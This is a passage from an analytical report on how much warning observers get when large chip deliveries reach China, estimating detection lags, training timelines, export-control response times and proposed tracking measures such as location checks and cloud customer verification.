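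Nvidia is also unlikely to have recorded the missing sales in an earlier quarter. Kessler called shipments trivial on 14 July, and the previous quarter ended on 26 July, so Nvidia would have had to ship more than half a million chips in 12 days. Those chips would have made up 14% of the $96.2 billion in revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter. Sales after 25 October are just as unlikely, because the press reported the stockpile in early November and Nvidia's forecast for the new quarter included no licensed Hopper sales.

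Alternatively, Nvidia may have shipped the chips but not yet recorded them as sold, for example because the buyers only have to pay once Beijing lets the chips in. Nvidia would then normally count them as inventory at what they cost to make. At its usual gross margin of 75%, that is about $6,750 per chip, or $3.4 billion for 511,000 chips. Nvidia's published accounts do not separate inventory for China, so this amount would be hard for an outsider to isolate.

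Other companies may own the chips. If Nvidia sold them to server manufacturers or distributors outside China, it may have counted the sales under another country. The $13.8 billion would be 13% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Some of the chips might also have come from older stocks, although exporters would still have needed US licences to send them to Hong Kong legally.

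The number may be wrong. It comes from two unnamed people, and they or someone before them may have confused chips on order with chips in storage. They could also have mistaken 75,000 chips for 75,000 eight-chip servers, which would give a total of exactly 600,000 chips. A figure of 75,000 chips would fit Nvidia's accounts. This is speculation, but such an error would be easy to make.

US customs duties could help decide between these explanations, because the 25% tariff applies when the chips enter the United States, whoever owns them and whenever Nvidia records the sale. The duty on 600,000 H200s would be about $4 billion at the reported price, compared with $600 million on the sales in Nvidia's accounts. If duties for the second half of 2026 are far below $4 billion, the stockpile is probably much smaller than reported, unless importers declared a much lower value or did not pay the tariff.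 For now, an overstated number, unrecorded sales and other owners are all possible.

The answer would change the expected timing. If the 600,000 chips exist, outsiders learned of a very large influx before it reached the mainland, but if the real number is 75,000, there is much less to come. The timing is harder to judge because, according to The Next Web, engineers on the mainland can use chips in Hong Kong over a network. When measuring warning time, any chips running there count as having already arrived, even if the city has too little power for most of the stockpile.

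### How far four cases can be generalised

Three of the influxes involved legal purchases, and in each of them an early report of orders greatly overstated what arrived soon afterwards.

| Influx | Reported orders | Comparable deliveries or sales | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | $5 billion | $1 billion due before the end of 2023 | At most about 20% |
| H20 | At least $16 billion | $4.6 billion sold by April 2025 | At most 29% |
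| H200 | About 2 million chips | At most 89,000 in the quarter to October 2026 | At most about 4% |

The shares are not strictly comparable, since some orders were for later delivery and new restrictions interrupted all three flows. But in each case, an observer who assumed that every chip ordered would arrive would have expected at least three times as many chips as actually did. This affects the warning time because training a model of a given size takes longer with fewer chips.

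The cases cannot show how often observers recognise an influx in time, because they include only influxes that someone found evidence of. People also investigated DeepSeek-V3's hardware afterwards because the model was famous. A less successful model trained on the same number of chips might never have attracted that attention.

Warning time also depends heavily on which model the analyst chooses. For the A800 and H800, replacing V3 with DeepSeek-Coder shortens it from 505 days to 85. Another company may have used the chips earlier, which would shorten it further.

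The four influxes are not independent tests. All of them involve China and a single chip company, and the evidence for several comes from reports by the same news agency. The evidence available to observers has also changed. In 2023 they had neither the special US tariff nor a way to recognise chips from a model's weights, and the licence data of November 2026 became public only because a committee chairman chose to release them. Past delays show what can happen, but four are too few to calculate the probability of a warning next time.

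## The lags set against the conversion time

When licensed chips go into an empty data hall that already has power, outsiders typically have almost eight months of warning before a new base model comes out. That warning shrinks to six to twelve weeks if the developer only post-trains an existing model. With smuggled chips or computing rented abroad, outsiders typically have no warning.

### Warning time by route

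Each warning time is the conversion time minus the detection lag, using durations from the engineering records, the release calendars and the past influxes. The low value assumes that evidence arrives late and that the developer installs the chips quickly, post-trains an existing model for 45 days and uses it at once. The central value assumes a typical installation time, 105 days of training and another 90 days until release. The high value assumes slow installation and the earliest evidence.

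All the numbers in the next table are days from arrival.

| Route | Conversion: fast | Typical | Slow | Detection: late | Typical | Early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed chips, new site | 167 | 375 | 735 | 113 | 35 | −13 |
| Licensed chips, powered empty hall | 75 | 270 | 345 | 113 | 35 | −13 |
| Stockpile released at once | 75 | 270 | 345 | 50 | 35 | −30 |
| Smuggling in small lots | 75 | 270 | 345 | 426 | 320 | 183 |
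| Computing rented abroad | 46 | 225 | 315 | – | – | – |

For licensed chips, the late value is the longest wait for Nvidia's accounts, the typical value is the time until the press reports deliveries, and the early value is the time until the US duty figures appear, if the chips stop in Hong Kong on the way. A released stockpile takes up to 50 days to appear in Chinese import figures, but a leak about Beijing's decision could come a month before the chips, as it did in July 2026. For smuggling, the values are 6 to 14 months, the time that passed before prosecutors made most of the American cases public.

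Arrival dates for rented chips are mostly unknown, so the low and high warning times for that route come from DeepSeek V4, whose developer either rented its Blackwell chips or had them smuggled in. The central value of zero is a judgement, based on the assumption that outsiders start asking about the source of the computing power on the day a surprisingly good model appears.

The next table gives the resulting warning times, rounded to five days.

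| Route | First reliable signal | Low | Central | High | Recognition in the central case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed chips, new site | Press report of deliveries | 55 | 340 | 750 | Before |
| Licensed chips, powered empty hall | Press report of deliveries | −40 | 235 | 360 | Before |
| Stockpile released at once | Chinese import figures | 25 | 235 | 375 | Before |
| Smuggling in small lots | Criminal charges | −350 | −50 | 160 | After |
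| Computing rented abroad | The released model | −200 | 0 | 135 | After |

The low and high values each combine extremes, so they are not the ends of a probability interval. The 750 days for a new site is especially unlikely, because the chips would have to sit unused during 18 months of construction. The owner would probably move them to another hall or sell them.

The summer deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent are a partial check. If the chips arrived in mid-July 2026 and went into powered halls, a post-trained model could have been in use by the end of September, while a new base model would typically follow in April 2027. Nobody had identified such a model by early December, which is therefore weak evidence about how the companies are using the chips.

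### Two timelines from the first day of a quarter

Suppose 100,000 licensed H200s reached mainland China on 27 July 2026, the first day of an Nvidia quarter, after a month's journey from the United States, and Nvidia recorded the sale that day. In the slow timeline, the buyer needs 122 days to install the chips, 90 to train a new model and 30 to release it. In the fast one, it installs them in 30 days and post-trains an existing model for 45.

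| Day | New evidence for outsiders | Slow timeline | Fast timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Installation starts | Installation starts |
| 8 | US duty figures for June | Installation | Installation |
| 24 | China's detailed import figures for July | Installation | Installation |
| 30 | None | Installation | Post-training starts |
| 35 | Press report of deliveries | Installation | Post-training |
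| 75 | None | Installation | Better model in use |
| 113 | Nvidia's accounts | Installation | Model in use for 38 days |
| 122 | None | Training starts | – |
| 212 | None | Training ends | – |
| 242 | None | Release | – |

In the slow timeline, every source is early enough. Nvidia's accounts come out nine days before training starts and 129 days before release, and a press report gives 207 days of warning. The real warning could be longer, because the timeline uses 30 days to release when three months is typical.

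In the fast timeline, the duty figures give 67 days of warning, the Chinese import figures 51 and the press report 40. But an observer who waits for Nvidia's accounts learns of the chips more than five weeks after the developer has the better model.

The result also depends on the date the chips arrive. Chips that arrive more than 38 days into the quarter would appear in Nvidia's accounts before the fast timeline ends. The Chinese figures come out unusually soon in this example because 27 July is near the end of the month. If the chips had arrived on 1 August, the detailed figures would have come out around day 50, leaving 25 days.

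Larger deliveries of chips are easier to notice in customs data. By the earlier thresholds, 100,000 H200s would stand out even under a commodity code with several billion dollars of monthly trade, but 10,000 would stand out only under a code with much less trade. The press is therefore likely to be the first useful source on small deliveries, even though the import figures come out sooner.

### Powered space for 600,000 H200s

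Releasing the whole Hong Kong stockpile would create a much larger influx, if the reported 600,000 H200s exist. In August, Tom's Hardware relayed a report that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, which makes a stockpile of this size somewhat more plausible. Beijing would have to change its procedure to release the chips all at once, because its economic planning commission decides on each purchase separately.

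At about 130 megawatts per 100,000 H100s, and with H200s using about as much electricity, the stockpile would need

6 × 130 MW = 780 MW

This number depends on how much electricity the cooling and other equipment use. The ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use for satellite detection gives 600 megawatts, and the ratio from the first Colossus site gives more than 800.

The next table shows how many chips a given amount of free powered space could hold and how long those chips would take to match the training compute of Grok 4.

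| Free powered space (MW) | H200s in use | Share of the stockpile | Days to match Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38,000 | 6% | 430 |
| 100 | 77,000 | 13% | 215 |
| 200 | 154,000 | 26% | 107 |
| 400 | 308,000 | 51% | 54 |
| 780 | 600,000 | 100% | 28 |

Even if all the chips are assigned to one training run, a power shortage can add months to the conversion time for a new base model. With only 100 megawatts available, seven-eighths of the stockpile would at first stay in boxes, and the run would take seven months.

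Post-training needs much less space, because 10,000 H200s can be enough. A power shortage would hardly delay that first improvement, but it would limit how many companies could make one at the same time.

Developers can use the remaining chips only as they build more capacity. If x megawatts are free at the start and developers add y megawatts a month, the whole stockpile is running after (780 − x)/y months. With 200 megawatts free and 50 more each month, that takes almost a year. The Next Web reports that in June 2026 Beijing drafted a $295 billion plan for domestic AI data centres, but sites started then would mostly open in 2027 or 2028.

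Slow deliveries would also make the stockpile harder to see. Hong Kong handled about $124 billion of China's chip imports from January to May, according to The Next Web, or about $25 billion a month. With 30% variation, an increase has to exceed about $15 billion to stand out. The stockpile is worth $16.2 billion at the reported price, so it would barely stand out if it crossed in one month and would not stand out if it crossed over two. Narrower commodity codes would show smaller increases, but the central detection lag of 35 days still depends on a sudden release.

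### The assumptions that matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time for chips that go into a powered hall, starting from the central warning time of 235 days.

| Changed assumption | Warning time (days) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips, discovered after 320 days | −50 | −285 |
| Post-training for 45 days and immediate use | 85 | −150 |
| Evidence only from Nvidia's accounts, after 113 days | 157 | −78 |
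| Installation in 30 days | 190 | −45 |
| Installation in 150 days | 310 | +75 |
| Release after 210 days | 355 | +120 |
| Training for 240 days | 370 | +135 |

Warning time depends most on whether the chips travel legally, because smuggling removes the sources that work within weeks. For licensed chips, post-training an existing model reduces warning time the most, by 150 days. Ninety of those days come from assuming that the developer uses the model immediately. If release took another six weeks, the warning time would be 130 days.

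No single change makes the warning time negative for licensed chips. Even if the developer uses the chips for post-training and the observer relies on Nvidia's accounts, seven days of warning remain. The warning disappears only if the developer also installs the chips in 30 days, as in the fast timeline. An observer who follows the press and customs data can therefore misjudge the developer's speed somewhat and still have warning.

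Knowing what the developer plans to do would help more than better estimates of installation time. An observer could look for a strong base model that has so far had little post-training, or for job advertisements and papers about reinforcement learning. If the developer has such a model, it is safer to assume the shorter warning time.

### Combining weak signals

Several weak signals can justify a response weeks before a strong one arrives. Suppose that an analyst puts the chance of a large delivery at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Three things then happen: US duties on Taiwanese computer hardware rise, H200 servers become cheaper in China, and a large Chinese company clears out a powered hall. If each is three times as likely with a delivery as without one, and they are independent, the odds become

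(1/9) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%. One signal alone would have raised the probability to 25%, and two would have raised it to 50%. In the example above, if all three appeared by day 35, the analyst could act 78 days before Nvidia published its accounts.

Signals with the same origin should not be multiplied in this way. The Next Web and Tom's Hardware both took their reports of the August deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent from the Financial Times. The second article should leave the odds unchanged, because once the first has appeared, the second is about equally likely whether or not the chips have arrived.

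The Reuters report that CNA carried in November was better confirmation, because Reuters had its own source for the claim that several large companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Reuters may still have spoken to the same person as the outlet that first reported the claim, and its confirmation came 80 days later.

Dependence between different kinds of evidence can be harder to spot. If traders cut their prices because they read about a delivery, the lower prices add little evidence beyond the news report. In the example, two signals with a common origin would count as one, and the probability would be 50% instead of 75%. An analyst can reduce this problem by recording when each signal appeared. A price that fell before the press report is much more informative than one that fell the day after.

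### How much time remains for a response

Warning time is useful only if it is longer than the response time, as in Gan's condition for a broken pause. Past US export controls give a rough idea of how long a response takes.

| Response | First public sign | Takes effect | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement for the H20 | Reports of rising orders, late February 2025 | 9 April 2025 | About 45 |
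| Ban on the A800 and H800, counted from the large orders | Order report, 9 August 2023 | 23 October 2023 | 75 |
| The same ban, counted from the A800's appearance | Press report, November 2022 | 23 October 2023 | About 340 |
| Rule on remote access, new customers | Report of an official review, August 2026 | 19 November 2026 | About 90 |
| The same rule, existing customers | Report of an official review, August 2026 | 17 February 2027 | About 180 |

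The H20 requirement was fast because the government could inform Nvidia directly instead of writing a general rule. The slower responses needed new definitions that would apply to many companies. Officials may have started work before the first public sign, so the true response times could be longer than these lags.

Rules also need corrections after publication. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its stricter chip controls on 17 October 2023, 375 days after the original ones. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* reports that the corrections followed on 29 March 2024, 164 days later. The last step can be faster, because the government can put rules into effect before officially publishing them. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the December 2024 rules took effect on 2 December, three days before publication, although companies had until 31 December to comply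 with some parts.

A published rule may also go unenforced. In January 2025, the Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew the rule 22 months later and noted that nobody had enforced it.

A typical response takes 90 days, which in the central case leaves 145 days to spare for a powered hall and 250 for a new site. A response as slow as the one to the A800 would come about 105 days too late for the powered hall and just in time for the new site. In the fast timeline, a press report gives 40 days of warning, and even a response as quick as the H20 requirement would come about five days too late.

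These margins apply to responses that still work after the chips have arrived, such as repairing software. A new export rule cannot stop those chips, and it can also exempt others already in transit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that shipments in transit when the November rule appeared had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

Washington has even less control over the Hong Kong stockpile. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China. The chips are therefore already in the country the United States licensed them for, and moving them to the mainland probably requires no further US approval unless they go to a different buyer.

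Rented chips are the exception, because the owner can end a customer's access in the middle of a training run. A warning that comes after the rental has started can still allow the owner to cut off access before the model is finished.

### Learning of the chips sooner

Four measures could speed up detection. The table gives their status in early December 2026 and a rough estimate of the time each would save if companies comply.

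| Measure | Legal status | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks on chips | Bill close to passage; Nvidia has announced its own requirement | About 290 days for smuggled chips |
| Monthly delivery reports | In force for some exports to five countries | About 50 days compared with Nvidia's accounts |
| Weekly sharing of customs records | Foreign records would require agreements between governments | About 45 days compared with monthly US figures |
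| Customer checks by cloud providers | In force since 19 November | Up to about 225 days for rented chips |

#### Location checks

A location check measures how quickly a chip answers servers in known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. Delaying the answer can make a chip appear farther away but never closer. But Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracts the chip's secret key could have another machine answer from the approved location.

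With monthly checks, officials might notice a missing chip within about 30 days instead of the 320 typical of the court cases, an estimated gain of 290 days. The gain would be small for licensed deliveries that the press already reports within five weeks.

Nvidia already has software for this purpose, called Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as a program on the customer's servers that sends technical data to an Nvidia cloud service. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also inspect chips at customers' sites, but has not disclosed any penalties.

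The software works on the H200's generation of chips but is least useful there because, according to TecnoAndroid, only newer generations can prove their identity cryptographically. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) also cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Hong Kong borders the mainland city of Shenzhen, so a check this coarse might not show whether a chip had crossed the border.

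Broken machines would also cause false alarms. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 12,500 servers if each holds eight. At Imbue's 3% weekly failure rate for a new cluster, 375 servers with 3,000 chips would fail every week. Established clusters probably fail less often, but an inspector would still have to tell stolen servers from broken ones.

A legal requirement is close but would take effect slowly. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. The act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, quotes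 a March version of the act that gives the department up to a year. If that deadline remains, chips that enter a powered hall on the day the act becomes law could typically produce a new model three months before the deadline.

Rehman also objects that the March version allows "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows the date can move chips back before the inspectors arrive, so inspections should be random or at very short notice.

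The chip industry's US trade association called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But a congressman who co-sponsors the act said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes the association's objection much less convincing, at least for simple checks. Cost is also a weaker objection for software, since Fleet Intelligence is free (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Inspections are more expensive because someone has to visit each site.

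Privacy may be the harder problem. Chinese regulators have asked whether location software is a back door into their companies' systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Nvidia says it is not, and that it cannot switch chips off remotely. But a Chinese buyer has little reason to send data about its servers to an American company, and Beijing could forbid it.

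#### Delivery reports and customs records

The November rule already requires fast reports for some sales. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), American companies can receive advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without a licence only if the US government gets monthly reports of the transactions. These are due on the first business day of the following month and name the parties, destination, product and quantity.

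Under the same deadline, reports of licensed sales to China would lag by about 17 days on average and roughly 34 at most, compared with 68 and 113 for Nvidia's accounts. The reports would go to officials, so the public would benefit only if the government published totals. Companies could reasonably object to publishing each customer's purchases, but a monthly total for all buyers would reveal much less and still show an influx of chips.

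US customs officials also receive declarations long before the statistics come out. If they shared chip declarations with export-control officials every week, after two days of processing, the average delay would be 2 + 7/2 = 5.5 days instead of 51. Records from transit countries would be harder to get, because they contain confidential business information and another government would have to agree. Malaysia may become an early case, since its trade minister wants data centres to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

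Neither measure would catch smugglers who lie on the forms. Faster records would also help little with the last step, from Hong Kong to the mainland, because Beijing controls those records and has no obvious reason to share them early.

#### Customer checks

Cloud providers are in the best position to detect a rental because they know about the customer before training starts. In the central case, a check on the day of access would happen 225 days before the model's release, whereas outsiders now typically learn of the rental at release.

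The November rule requires a licence if a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US measure of chip speed, to a company with headquarters in China or another listed country. The Vanguard USA reports an estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier cannot avoid the rule by not asking about a data centre's customers, and if the data centre refuses to provide that information, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

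A developer could try to stay below the limit. With 750 H200s, the post-training example that takes 10,000 chips 23 days would take about ten months. Matching the original speed would require 13 or 14 rentals of that size. This would be illegal without a licence, because the rule adds together linked data centres that share work, but different providers may not know that they have the same customer. A developer could also use front companies to get around the checks, since providers have to rely partly on what customers say about who owns them.

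The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, and had supported a separate bill to give it power to regulate this, so a court could decide that the bureau has exceeded its authority. The AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over chip exports, may settle the matter. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions on Chinese access to overseas data centres, and Eastland reports that the act is going into the defence bill too.

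#### Lost sales

A former US congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the chip bills would drive customers to foreign suppliers. He compares the bills to the strict satellite export rules he voted for in 1998, after which foreign manufacturers advertised satellites without American parts. He also cites Huawei's sales of 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

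Those sales do not show that tracking drives customers away, because they took place before any tracking requirement and while Beijing was discouraging purchases from Nvidia. But the argument matters for warning time as well as Nvidia's revenue, because US duty figures, Nvidia's accounts and Fleet Intelligence do not cover Huawei's chips. If strict checks led many foreign data centres to buy from Huawei, American officials would get earlier warning, but only about a shrinking share of the world's AI chips.
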